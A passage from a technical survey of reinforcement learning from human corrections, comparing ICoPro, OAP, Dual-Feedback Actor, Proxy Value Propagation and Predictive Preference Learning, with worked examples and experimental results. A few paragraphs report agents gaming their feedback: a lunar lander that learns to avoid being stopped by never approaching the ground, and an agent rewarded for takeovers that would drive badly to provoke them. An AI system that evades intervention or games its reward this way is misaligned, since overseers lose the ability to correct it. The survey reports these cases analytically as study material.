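| Later state, before the correction | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| Later state, after fine-tuning | **0.575** | 0.525 | 0.40 |
| Earlier state, before the correction | 0.58 | **0.594** | 0.30 |
| Earlier state, after propagation | **0.58** | 0.569 | 0.30 |
| Later state, after the agent tries left | **0.70** | 0.525 | 0.40 |
| Earlier state, after more propagation | 0.58 | **0.693** | 0.30 |

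The margin loss starts at 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. Fine-tuning on the one correction raises the value of left and lowers that of straight by the same amount, until left leads by 0.05. The highest value in the later state falls from 0.60 to 0.575, which lowers the target for going straight in the earlier state from 0.594 to 0.569. Steering left becomes the best choice in that earlier state, even though nobody labelled it.

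However, the labeller did not ask for that change. A correction ranks two actions but doesn't indicate whether the later state is good. Fine-tuning lowers the highest value in the state if the rejected action was ahead by more than the margin, as here, and raises it if the action was ahead by less. The recording may contain no step in which the car steered left at that point, so the reward can't show how good the later state is until the agent acts on the correction. In the last two rows, the agent has tried steering left and found that it is worth 0.70, so going straight is again the best choice in the earlier state.

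The distance between actions doesn't matter in this example. The critic has a separate value for each action, and the loss doesn't treat right as further from left than straight is. ICoPro therefore makes none of the three smoothness assumptions, and a parked car in the lane causes no special difficulty. But ICoPro needs a short list of actions to find the one with the highest value, and a continuous steering angle provides no such list. Hester and colleagues suggest a regression loss for continuous actions, which would make distance matter again.

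### How large should the margin be?

Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. At a discount of 0.99, reaching it after five steps is worth 0.951 and after six steps 0.9415, so the action gap is about 0.0095. A margin of 1 is over a hundred times this gap, DQfD's margin of 0.8 is 84 times, and ICoPro's margin of 0.05 is five times.

In this task, an accurate critic can't satisfy a margin of 1, because the longer route would need a value below zero and no outcome has a negative value. Piot and colleagues argue that the expert's constraints are compatible with finding the best policy's Q-values, because a near-optimal expert satisfies them. Their argument holds for the order of the actions, but not for the size of the margin.

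In general, wasting a step without reward lowers an action's Q-value by 1 − γ times the value of what lies ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99, this gap reaches 0.05 only if the future is worth at least 5, which is plausible in a game with frequent rewards but impossible in the task above. Multiplying every reward by ten would make all the action gaps ten times larger without changing the best policy. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 would increase the gap caused by the sixth step to 0.059, which is enough for ICoPro's margin. A sensible margin therefore depends on both the scale of the rewards and the discount factor.

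### When the two losses disagree

If the recording contains only one of the two routes, the losses don't conflict, because no data determines the value of the other route. The conflict begins when the agent tries both. Suppose the labeller chose the six-step route, the data covers both routes equally, and the margin loss and the squared temporal-difference error have equal weight. For a critic that is a simple table, the sum of the losses is lowest at these values:

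| | Six-step route | Five-step route |
|---|---|---|
| True Q-values | 0.941 | 0.951 |
| Critic with a margin of 0.05 | 0.971 | 0.921 |
| Critic with a margin of 0.8 | 1.346 | 0.546 |

The larger margin distorts the values much more. It pushes one above 1, the highest possible return in this task, and the temporal-difference loss propagates such errors to earlier states. But the critic ranks the longer route higher with either margin. A smaller margin makes the values more accurate without making it easier for the reward to override a bad label.

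That depends on the weight of the margin loss. If the weight is w, the reward outweighs the label only when the labelled action is worse by more than w, whatever the margin. With a weight of 1, the reward never outweighs the label here, because no two outcomes differ by more than 1.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, found this behaviour in DQfD. They built a small grid world with two routes to a reward of 1 and demonstrated only the longer one. Once the agents could act for themselves, DQfD stayed on the longer route, while their own method, which has no margin loss, found the shorter one. In a racing game, they replaced 30 percent of the demonstrated actions with the ones a trained agent valued least. This hurt DQfD badly, though less than it hurt behaviour cloning.

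ICoPro could get stuck in the same way. Its corrections stay in use for the rest of training, and each update draws as many corrections as recorded steps. Since there are far fewer corrections, each one has much more influence than a single recorded step.

### Margins that vary

Kim and colleagues had already noted that each example could have its own margin, but did not pursue the idea. Driving into a ditch, for example, would get a larger margin than wasting a step. But it is hard to find out how strong each preference is. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, bases the margin for each answer on how far its reward falls below that of the best answer. This works because every answer already has a reward. A labeller who corrects "straight" to "left" provides no such number, and people find it hard to give consistent ones.

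Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace the number with another comparison. They ask which of two preferences is stronger, and use the model's current gap for the weaker one as the margin for the stronger one. A driving labeller could say that avoiding the ditch matters more than saving a step. The critic would then have to put a larger gap between the two actions at the ditch than between the two routes, without exaggerating the difference between the routes.

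Their experiments used language models, and they derived the judgements of strength from other language models' scores. The best variant was about 8 percentage points more accurate at predicting preferences than the nearest alternative, and it even beat a version trained with the true margins. However, it became more accurate on weak preferences and less accurate on strong ones, and another variant produced better text. Q-values add a complication, because the temporal-difference loss also affects the gaps that would serve as margins.

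### Results with simulated labellers

Programs supplied the labels in ICoPro's main experiments. For each task, Jiang and colleagues trained a labeller with Rainbow, the Q-learning algorithm that ICoPro builds on. In each segment, the labeller corrected the agent's action in the state where its Q-values for its own action and the agent's differed most. Corrections seemed to matter most in these states, and a fixed margin was least likely to exceed the true gap there, but a person may not choose states as well.

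The labellers corrected at most 1 percent of the agent's steps. These are the average scores in four Atari games, with the smaller set of labels in the last column:

| Game | Labeller | Reward alone | Labels alone | Adapted DQfD | ICoPro | ICoPro, fewer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66.1 | 2.0 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 758 | 1,155 | 1,275 | 1,167 |
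| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,080 | 2,360 | 1,737 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 17,814 | 23,344 | 17,863 |

The adapted DQfD learned from corrections instead of demonstrations, but it used no fine-tuning or pseudo-labels. In Boxing, ICoPro scored much higher than this DQfD and nearly matched the labeller. Proxy Value Propagation, which pulls the Q-values of the chosen and rejected actions towards 1 and −1, scored only 7.8. Cutting the labels from 2,000 to 500 left ICoPro's average score almost unchanged, but the standard deviation across five training runs rose from 2.5 to 23.9.

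In Hero, ICoPro did worse than the labeller with 16,000 labels, and with 8,000 it did worse than training on the reward alone. In Alien, training on just the larger set of labels worked as well as the whole system. But those labels came from ICoPro's own training runs, so they covered the states that its improving policy reached.

The Atari scores provide little evidence about flawed rewards, because the labeller and the agent learned from the same reward. In Boxing, the labeller's advantage was that it had trained for 10 million steps and the agent for 500,000, so its corrections passed on the benefits of longer training.

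The highway experiments are a better test because the labeller learned from one reward, while the agents learned from five, two of which only penalised crashes. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro quickly approached the labeller's driving under the different rewards, while learning from the reward alone was unstable. The adapted DQfD did about as well as ICoPro here, so the extra phases mattered mainly in the harder Atari games.

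Removing parts of ICoPro usually lowered its scores. Without fine-tuning, its score fell from 61.5 to 51.8 in Boxing and from 23,344 to 8,398 in Hero. Without pseudo-labels, it scored 48.2 in Boxing and 17,805 in Hero, but removing them also doubled the weight on the corrections, which may account for some of the drop. In Battlezone with the smaller set of labels, however, the version without fine-tuning scored 21,253, higher than the full system's 19,969.

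### Wrong labels

To test robustness, the researchers replaced some corrections with random actions in highway driving, Boxing and Seaquest. ICoPro still performed well when fewer than 25 percent were random. Even at 50 percent, it could do much better than a labeller that took random actions half the time.

Random mistakes do fairly little harm, because they tend to point to different actions in similar states. The program also still chose which states to correct. A labeller who makes the same mistake every time is a bigger problem, so the researchers also tried weaker labellers. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an agent trained with corrections from a labeller that scored about −15 still scored above 10. But with a bad labeller, collecting more corrections could make the agent worse.

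### Labels from people

In a user study, people gave fewer than 500 corrections each for highway driving, Pong and Seaquest. The highway reward only penalised crashes, while the instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing. ICoPro averaged a speed of 29.0, close to the maximum of 30, and crashed in 22 percent of drives. Training on the same labels without the reward gave a speed of 27.9 and crashes in 41 percent of drives. ICoPro still crashed more than twice as often as the simulated labeller, which drove at about 24 and crashed in 10 percent of drives. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.8, compared with −11.3 for training on the labels alone.

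Seaquest was the most direct test of whether people can make up for something missing from the reward. In the game, a submarine shoots fish and rescues divers, but the reward did not properly count the rescues. After 100,000 steps, the agent trained with human corrections rescued 3.2 divers per game on average. The simulated labeller, which had trained on the reward for 4.6 million steps, rescued 1.9, and an agent trained on the human labels alone rescued 2.1.

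## Offline-with-Action-Preferences: asking which action is better without acting

ICoPro's agent keeps acting between rounds of labelling, so the reward can eventually show whether a correction helped. In medicine or on a public road, even a few trial actions by a half-trained policy may be too dangerous. The policy then has to learn from a fixed set of recorded actions, and training tends to move it towards untested actions outside that set. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking a labeller about those actions instead of trying them. Its method, Offline-with-Action-Preferences (OAP), asks whether the recorded action or the one the current policy would choose in the same state is better.

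### Changing the action that the policy copies

The main experiments add OAP to TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. TD3 is an actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which reduces overestimation. BC stands for behaviour cloning. The actor learns to maximise the average over the recording of

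λQ(s, π(s)) − [π(s) − a]²

where a is the recorded action. The first term favours actions that the critic values highly, and the second penalises any distance from the recording. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the balance.

The penalty is the same whether the policy has left the recording for a better action or a worse one. OAP therefore replaces a with the preferred action ã:

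λQ(s, π(s)) − [π(s) − ã]²

If the labeller prefers the recorded action, ã is a. Otherwise ã is the action that the policy chose when OAP asked the question.

Suppose steering runs from −1 (30 degrees right) to 1 (30 degrees left), and the recorded angle is 0.2, or 6 degrees left. The average Q-value is 5, so λ is 0.5. Near this angle, the critic's estimate rises by 0.8 per unit of steering. Apart from a constant, the TD3+BC objective is then 0.4π(s) − [π(s) − 0.2]², which is highest at 0.4, or 12 degrees. OAP now asks whether 6 or 12 degrees is better:

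| Objective | Angle to copy | Angle that maximises the objective |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 6 degrees | 12 degrees |
| OAP, labeller prefers 6 | 6 degrees | 12 degrees |
| OAP, labeller prefers 12 | 12 degrees | 18 degrees |

If the labeller prefers the recorded angle, the objective does not change, and the policy keeps choosing 12 degrees even though the labeller judged it worse. A margin loss would push the policy back toward the recorded angle, but OAP uses the comparison only to decide which action to copy. Its benefit has to come from states where the labeller prefers the policy's action and the policy can move further from the recording.

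The policy may then move too far. Suppose the best angle is 11 degrees and value falls off equally on both sides. The labeller prefers 12 to 6, so the policy moves to 18. In the next round the labeller prefers 6 to 18, and the policy returns to 12.

The labels don't enter the critic's loss either. If the critic overvalues 25 degrees, a comparison does not lower that estimate and can only make the policy less likely to choose 25 degrees, which keeps the error out of the temporal-difference targets. The squared penalty also assumes that nearer actions are better. If the recorded driver passed a parked car on the left and the critic assigns a higher value to passing on the right, the best compromise between the two terms may be to drive straight into the car.

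### RankNet labels the remaining states

Training lasts a million steps. Every 100,000 steps, OAP queries the labeller about 10,000 states. It picks the states where the policy's action is furthest from the recorded one in Euclidean distance, giving priority to states it has not queried before. It then trains a network called RankNet on all the answers so far and uses it to label the rest of the recording.

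RankNet comes from *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005), which used it to order web search results. The network gives each item a score, and its loss depends only on the difference between two scores. When the answer is definite, this is the logistic loss, with scores in place of Q-values. Burges and colleagues note that the loss grows only linearly when the scores are badly wrong, so a mislabelled pair should do less damage than it would under a squared error. The loss also accepts a probability as the answer, such as 0.5 for a tie, though OAP doesn't use this.

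In OAP, RankNet scores two actions in the same state. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so RankNet can reduce its loss only by scoring the actions differently. Beck's FNet could reduce its loss without distinguishing between actions, and its predictions depended mainly on the state.

On 12 recordings of simulated walking robots, OAP without RankNet's labels averaged 50.9, worse than the 56.4 of plain TD3+BC, which uses no preference labels. With RankNet, OAP averaged 64.9, close to the 66.7 it reached when the labeller could answer for every state. Yang and colleagues don't explain why OAP did worse than TD3+BC without RankNet. The cause may be that similar states receive conflicting targets when the labeller has approved the policy's action in one and the policy still has to copy the recorded action in the other.

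### Two guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove two propositions about a revised version of the recorded driver, one who takes the preferred action in each state. Neither proposition is about the policy that OAP trains.

The first assumes a perfect labeller, who knows Q*, the Q-values of the best policy. The revised driver's expected total reward then exceeds the original's by approximately the sum of Q*(s, ã) − Q*(s, a) over the states the original driver visits, with later visits discounted. This sum can't be negative, because the labeller always picks the action with the higher value.

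The approximation assumes that both drivers visit nearly the same states, on the grounds that there are few labels compared with the data. But RankNet labels the whole recording, and even one label can break the assumption. Suppose waiting behind a lorry is worth 5, and overtaking is worth 8 if an expert drives. The recorded driver always waited, and if they overtook, they would stay in the opposite lane too long and crash, for a total of 0. A perfect labeller prefers overtaking, because Q* measures an action's value when an expert drives afterwards. If the driver follows this correct label but otherwise drives as before, the total falls from 5 to 0.

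The second proposition allows for faulty labels. Suppose the labeller's Q-values are wrong by at most α for the original driver's actions and α̃ for the revised driver's. The improvement is then at least approximately

(improvement predicted by the labeller's Q-values) − 2(α̃ + α)ρ

where ρ is the largest discounted number of visits to any single state. The guarantee becomes empty when the error term is as large as the predicted improvement, since the revised driver may then be no better than the original, or worse.

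Yang and colleagues argue that ρ is tiny when a recording covers many states. With a million equally visited states and a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 0.0001, and even large errors would hardly matter. However, the proof wrongly bounds the sum of the errors over all states by twice the largest error. It uses a lemma about probability distributions, which doesn't apply here because errors in value don't add up to one. If a labeller is wrong by 0.1 in each of a million states, its errors add up to 100,000, but the proof's bound would be 0.2.

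Bounding the errors directly gives an error term of (α̃ + α)/(1 − γ), which doesn't grow with the number of states but doesn't shrink either. At a discount of 0.99, this is 100(α̃ + α), while the predicted improvement is 100 times the average gain per state. Improvement is therefore not guaranteed when α̃ + α is at least as large as the average gain. For example, it is not guaranteed if the labels predict an average gain of 0.03 but the labeller may be off by 0.05 on each action. The bound covers the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and in the harmful direction, so faulty labels can still help in practice.

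### Scores on recorded data

Yang and colleagues tested OAP on D4RL, a set of recordings from simulated robots. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert. They compared it with training on the recording alone and with online fine-tuning, in which the policy could then act for 100,000 steps. OAP had 100,000 questions instead. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Recordings | Recording alone | Online fine-tuning | OAP |
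|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (12) | 56.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| AntMaze (6) | 24.6 | 22.6 | 48.6 |
| Robot hand (2) | 70.5 | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| All 20 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 85.4 | 94.5 | 83.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.7 | 102.5 | 85.9 |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Most of OAP's advantage there comes from the two medium-sized mazes, where it scored 62.0 and 54.5 while the other two methods scored below 2. In the large mazes, it scored only 0 and 9.4.

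The last two rows cover two of the 12 walking recordings, both of which mix expert and mediocre behaviour. On these, OAP did much worse than online fine-tuning and slightly worse than using no labels. Letting the policy deviate from the recorded actions helps less when many of them are already good.

On the walking robots, asking all the questions after offline training worked about as well as spreading them out, but it worked much less well on AntMaze and the robot hand. Spreading out the online steps in the same way didn't help fine-tuning.

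Better offline training may help more than these labels. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) improved TD3+BC without preference labels by using deeper networks, normalising the critic's layers, and penalising the actor and critic separately for departing from the recorded data. For AntMaze they also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, which makes a goal 500 steps away worth 0.61 instead of 0.007. Their version, ReBRAC, averaged 76.8 on AntMaze and 75.4 across the 20 tasks in the table, compared with OAP's 62.2 across those tasks. The two teams tuned their systems differently, and OAP might improve ReBRAC as well, since it improved IQL, a stronger offline algorithm than TD3+BC on AntMaze and the robot hand. But much of OAP's gain on AntMaze seems to have been achievable without a labeller.

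### A trained expert answered every question

In each run, the answers to all 100,000 questions came from a trained expert's Q-function, not a person. The preferred action was the one with the higher Q-value. The expert had trained for 3 million steps for the walking robots and the hand, and for a million steps offline and then another million online for AntMaze. 100,000 questions therefore don't provide the same amount of information as 100,000 online steps, because each answer draws on the expert's much longer training.

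The experts were also strong, scoring between 105 and 125 on the walking robots and the hand. Yang and colleagues tried weaker experts on two hopper recordings, and OAP still beat online fine-tuning when its expert scored below 50. That is encouraging, but OAP works especially well on these recordings, and a weak Q-function makes different mistakes from a person. Unlike a Q-function, a person can get tired and give different answers to the same question.

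It is unknown whether people could judge which of two actions is better. An action for the AntMaze robot is a set of commands for eight joints, and few people could choose between two sets after seeing the robot at a single moment. Steering angles are easier to judge, but 100,000 answers would take about 139 hours at five seconds each, which is roughly the pace of CueLearner's labellers.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

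The choice of questions matters more when there are fewer of them. Yang and colleagues tested several parts of OAP, but not its rule of asking where the two actions are furthest apart. Distance is only a rough guide to importance, since a ten-degree difference in steering matters much more on a mountain road than in an empty car park.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, look for questions whose answers would change the system's value estimates. Their method compares 50-step segments of behaviour instead of single actions. It trains several reward models on the answers so far, along with a value function for each, and picks the two segments whose estimated difference in value varies most between the value functions. Suppose one value function gives the segments values of 8 and 5, and another gives them 4 and 6. The two functions rank the segments differently, so the answer will be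 evidence against one of them. If the second function instead gives 4 and 1, both functions put the difference at 3, and the answer can't distinguish between them.

With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 on AntMaze. A method that chose pairs by disagreement between reward models scored 27.1. A more controlled test on seven robot-arm tasks changed only the rule for selecting questions. Random selection averaged 58.1, selection by disagreement about reward 56.8, and OPRIDE's rule 83.5. The paper describes no human participants in these tests, so the answers presumably came from the tasks' true rewards.

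Disagreement about reward probably does so badly because the models can disagree about behaviour that no good policy would show. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a similar waste with agents that can act, because common selection rules often choose questions about behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. It proposes asking about the agent's most recent behaviour instead. An offline agent has no recent behaviour to ask about, but *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generates some by running the policy in a learned model of the environment. In every environment tested, asking about these simulated trajectories worked better than asking about recorded ones. OAP's questions always involve the current policy's action, but in recorded states that the policy might never reach.

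### Dual-Feedback Actor: comparisons from the agent's own critic

A system that already has a critic could also let the critic answer the questions. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, do this in Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), which can learn from outside comparisons, rewards or both. Unlike OAP's agent, DFA's acts during training. Its policy minimises

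ln(1 + exp(−α[ln π(a⁺|s) − ln π(a⁻|s)]))

which is the logistic loss on log-probabilities, with a scaling factor α (unrelated to the error bound above).

When rewards are available, the critic learns from them in the usual way, and DFA makes its own comparisons. It samples a state and the action taken there from the replay buffer, then finds the most similar other state in the buffer and uses that state's recorded action as the alternative. The critic estimates the Q-value of both actions in the first state, and the action with the higher value becomes a⁺. This uses distance between states to find a plausible alternative action, but doesn't assume that similar actions have similar values.

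The main theorem connects this loss to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. With a bonus of weight λ, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*/λ), where Q* now includes the bonus. Suppose a labeller prefers a to b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]))

where a larger β means more consistent answers. If every pair of actions is equally likely to come up and the policy can set each probability separately, minimising DFA's loss gives exactly SAC's best policy with λ = α/β.

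The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, the policy must correctly predict how often the labeller prefers each action. With β = 1, a labeller prefers an action worth 7.0 to one worth 6.6 about 60 percent of the time. With α = 0.2, the policy predicts that frequency when it makes the better action 7.4 times as likely as the other. SAC with λ = 0.2 gives the same ratio.

The comparisons DFA generates itself don't meet the theorem's conditions. The action with the higher Q-value always wins, whether it leads by 0.4 or by 4, so the labels don't record the size of the gap. If one action always beats another, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of their probabilities grows, so training can push the ratio past 7.4. DFA could instead draw each winner at random with the probability in the formula. If all pairs were equally likely, it would then have the same target policy as SAC's update, but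 would use noisier information from the same critic.

These comparisons therefore add no information about the task, because the critic learned only from the rewards and each comparison contains only part of what it learned. If the critic overvalues an action, the comparison has the same error, and Khorasani and colleagues list errors from early Q-values among the method's limitations. RankNet and ICoPro's pseudo-labels also only spread existing information, but some of it came from an outside labeller.

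DFA's comparisons could still make training more stable. DFA uses the critic to evaluate only actions from the buffer, whereas SAC uses it to evaluate actions that the policy proposes, including ones that the critic may overvalue because the agent has rarely tried them. In six simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, DFA matched or beat SAC on four and learned smoothly. It also solved a fifth task, driving a car out of a valley, for which the researchers found no settings that worked for SAC. Khorasani and colleagues suggest that the comparisons filter out noise. However, both algorithms used a buffer of only 20,000 steps, while SAC normally uses about a million, so the advantage might shrink in a standard setup.

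They also conclude that numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance. This experiment can't support that conclusion, because the critic used to make every comparison was learning from those rewards throughout.

In a second experiment, DFA learned from simulated labellers' comparisons without seeing any rewards. The task was a five-by-five grid in which 40 percent of moves went the wrong way. DFA learned faster than methods that first fit a reward model, and performed almost as well as an agent that had the true rewards. But each answer was the majority vote of 500 labellers. If one labeller is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern on a larger grid with a single labeller per question. All of these labellers compared whole trajectories, so DFA's loss for single actions has been tested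 only on labels from its own critic.

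## Takeovers in driving simulators: Proxy Value Propagation and Predictive Preference Learning

A person supervising a partly trained driving agent can supply comparisons without answering any questions, and these comparisons can add new information, unlike those from Dual-Feedback Actor's critic. When the person takes the wheel, the same state has two actions, the person's action a_h and the agent's proposed action a_n. Several systems treat this *takeover* as a comparison in which the person prefers a_h to a_n. The agent keeps proposing actions while the person drives, so at ten steps a second, a three-second takeover yields 30 comparisons.

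### What a takeover assumes

These comparisons are correct only if the person notices problems in time, acts better than the agent would have, and leaves good actions alone.

People often react late. *ValueFormer* (2026), a system that detects robot failures, therefore dates each failure 1.5 seconds before the takeover and ignores the 3.5 seconds before that as ambiguous. For the car, 1.5 seconds is 15 steps, so the agent may have made its mistake 15 steps earlier and be steering sensibly by the time the person grabs the wheel. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they tended to take over when progress had stalled for a while. The robot's action at those moments was about as good as at other times, so the people were objecting more to a stretch of behaviour than to the single action treated as worse in the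 comparison.

The person may also act no better than the agent, since, as *RLIF* (2023) points out, a good judge of actions isn't always good at the task. In the driving experiments below, the person also could not see the agent's proposed actions during a takeover. Suppose the person has brought the car back to the middle of the lane and is steering 2 degrees left, while the agent proposes 1 degree. The recording marks 1 degree as rejected, although nobody judged it.

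A person who takes over whenever they would have steered differently may reject good actions. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) notes that this rule assumes an optimal teacher. It proposes that the teacher take over only when doing so would raise the expected return by more than a set amount.

Most systems also treat the absence of a takeover as approval, so an agent can learn to avoid takeovers without learning to do the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a program that stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground altogether. In another test, delaying the stops made this kind of training less effective. The person's own driving partly fills the gap by showing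 the agent what to do instead. *MILE* (2025) instead models why a person does or does not take over.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) allows for late reactions by labelling whole stretches of driving. A network gives each action a cost, which must be below a threshold in the early part of the agent's drive and above it in the last stretch before the takeover. During the takeover, the person's action must have a lower cost than every other action. Hinge losses penalise violations, and there is no temporal-difference loss. In driving tests, the policy needed about a minute of human control to learn to avoid collisions. However, someone has to choose in advance how long the last stretch before a takeover is.

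### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, label only the takeover itself and let temporal-difference learning carry the labels to other states. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), uses no reward. For each step of a takeover, the critic's loss includes

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

and for every recorded step, whoever was driving, it includes

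[Q(s, a) − γQ̄(s′, a′)]²

This is the ordinary temporal-difference loss without the reward, where a is the action the car took. Q no longer estimates future reward, so Peng and colleagues call it a proxy value. The actor chooses a′ in driving, while in tasks with a short list of actions, a′ is the one with the highest Q. Each update uses equal numbers of steps from the person and the agent, so that the agent's steps don't outnumber the person's as takeovers become rare.

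Suppose the agent goes straight in two successive states. In the third, it proposes going straight again, but the person takes over and steers 6 degrees left. If the critic meets the fixed targets exactly and γ is 0.99, the values are:

| | First state, straight | Second state, straight | Third state, straight | Third state, 6 degrees left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | none | none | −1 | 1 |
| Value if the policy still goes straight in the third state | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1 | 1 |
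| Value once the policy steers left there | 0.98 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 |

At first, the rejection spreads backwards and lowers the value of the steps that led to the takeover. Once the policy has learned to copy the person in the third state, the critic values those steps almost as highly as the person's own action. That makes sense if the agent can now recover, but the critic's values no longer discourage it from getting into trouble.

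The critic can even give a higher value to drifting towards an earlier takeover than to staying in the lane, because values shrink by 1 percent for each step to the next state that the person demonstrated. If staying in the lane leads to such a state only after 20 steps, its value is 0.82, compared with 0.98 for drifting. Peng and colleagues advised people to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, which should reduce the problem because it also gives ordinary driving a value of 1.

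Fixed values avoid a problem with the more obvious choice, rewards of 1 and −1. A temporal-difference loss requires the next state, which is unknown for the rejected action because nobody carried it out, so only the person's steps could receive a reward. The agent would then get the most reward by driving so badly that the person always took over. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, the policy learned nothing.

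### Fixed targets and margins

Multiplying out the loss for a takeover step gives

Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 − 2[Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_n)]

The last term pushes the two values apart, like a loss on their difference. The squares hold both values near zero, which a margin loss does not do. If the critic gives the human's action a value of 4 and the agent's action a value of 2, a hinge loss with a margin of 2 is zero, while PVP's loss is 9 + 9 = 18. When a critic also learns from a reward, both values must be able to rise or fall together, because even the best action has a low value when a crash is unavoidable. PVP has no reward, so the fixed targets set the overall level of the values.

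The fixed targets also require a gap of 2 between the values of every pair, however similar the actions. If the person steers 6 degrees and the agent proposed 5.5, the value must rise from −1 to 1 within half a degree, which violates the bounded-rate assumption for any L below 4 per degree. A margin of 0.05, as in ICoPro, would require a rise of only 0.1 per degree. If the two actions are identical, the critic's error is smallest when it values both at 0, because the target of −1 for the agent's correct proposal cancels the target of 1 for the person's action.

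Peng and colleagues tried a loss without the squares, taken from an offline method called Conservative Q-Learning. The values grew much larger, and the success rate in one driving simulator fell from 73 to 27 percent. This suggests pushing values apart without limit is harmful. It isn't evidence against a hinge loss, which stops pushing them apart once the gap reaches the margin.

### PVP with people at the wheel

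Five students with driving licences and experience of video games supervised the agents, and no program stood in for them during training. The main tests used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. The agents trained on 50 scenes and then drove alone in 50 others. With a keyboard as the control device, the results were:

| Method | Steps driven by a person | All training steps | Crashes in training | Success in tests |
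|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, with reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |
| SAC, with reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| PVP without temporal-difference loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 22% |
| PVP with reward | 12,800 | 40,000 | 30 | 75.5% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 85.7% |

PVP needed much less human driving and reached its destination far more often than HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression, which learn by copying actions. It matched SAC in one twenty-fifth of the steps, with few crashes during training. In the tests, however, it crashed 0.90 times per drive, compared with 0.47 for TD3.

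Most of PVP's success seems to depend on carrying labels to other states, since its success rate fell to 22 percent without the temporal-difference loss. But that figure and those for the copying methods have no measure of variation between runs, and all the results are for the best version of the agent saved during training. PVP succeeded in 81 percent of drives after training with a steering wheel and 92 percent after training with a gamepad.

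In CARLA, a city driving simulator, PVP succeeded in 73 percent of drives after 24,000 steps, of which people drove 6,600. Intervention Weighted Regression reached 60 percent. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training with PVP took 16 minutes and 1,200 steps of human driving.

The agent also has to behave predictably enough for a person to take over in time. PVP normally uses a deterministic policy. When Peng and colleagues used a stochastic one instead, success in CARLA fell to 20 percent and people had to drive nearly twice as many steps. The car swerved often, and people found it hard to react when it suddenly headed for the side of the road.

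They also derive a limit on undesired actions during training. Suppose the person fails to stop an undesired action in 1 percent of all steps, drives 40 percent of the time and makes mistakes in 2 percent of the steps they drive. Undesired actions then make up at most 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 percent of all steps. This limit applies only while a person is supervising, not when the trained agent drives alone.

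Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added behaviour cloning to PVP's actor and trained two real robots, one four-legged and one wheeled. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, with 20 trials for each type of obstacle, the robot avoided 85 percent of fixed obstacles and 90 percent of moving people. A policy that only cloned a similar amount of human driving avoided 50 and 45 percent. They did not run the original PVP on the robots, so these trials don't show how much the added cloning helped.

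### Predictive Preference Learning

PVP propagates labels back to the steps before a takeover. But when a person takes over early, the car never reaches the dangerous states it was heading for, so the recording contains no examples of how to act in them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) propagates labels forward into those states.

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if the agent keeps repeating its current action. It draws this path on the screen, so the person can see a crash coming and take over before it happens. At every step of a takeover, PPL predicts the agent's path again. It copies the pair of actions a_h and a_n from the current state to the first L predicted states, so each step provides five comparisons when L = 4.

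The policy minimises the average over these comparisons of

ln(1 + exp(−β[ln π(a_h|s̃) − ln π(a_n|s̃)]))

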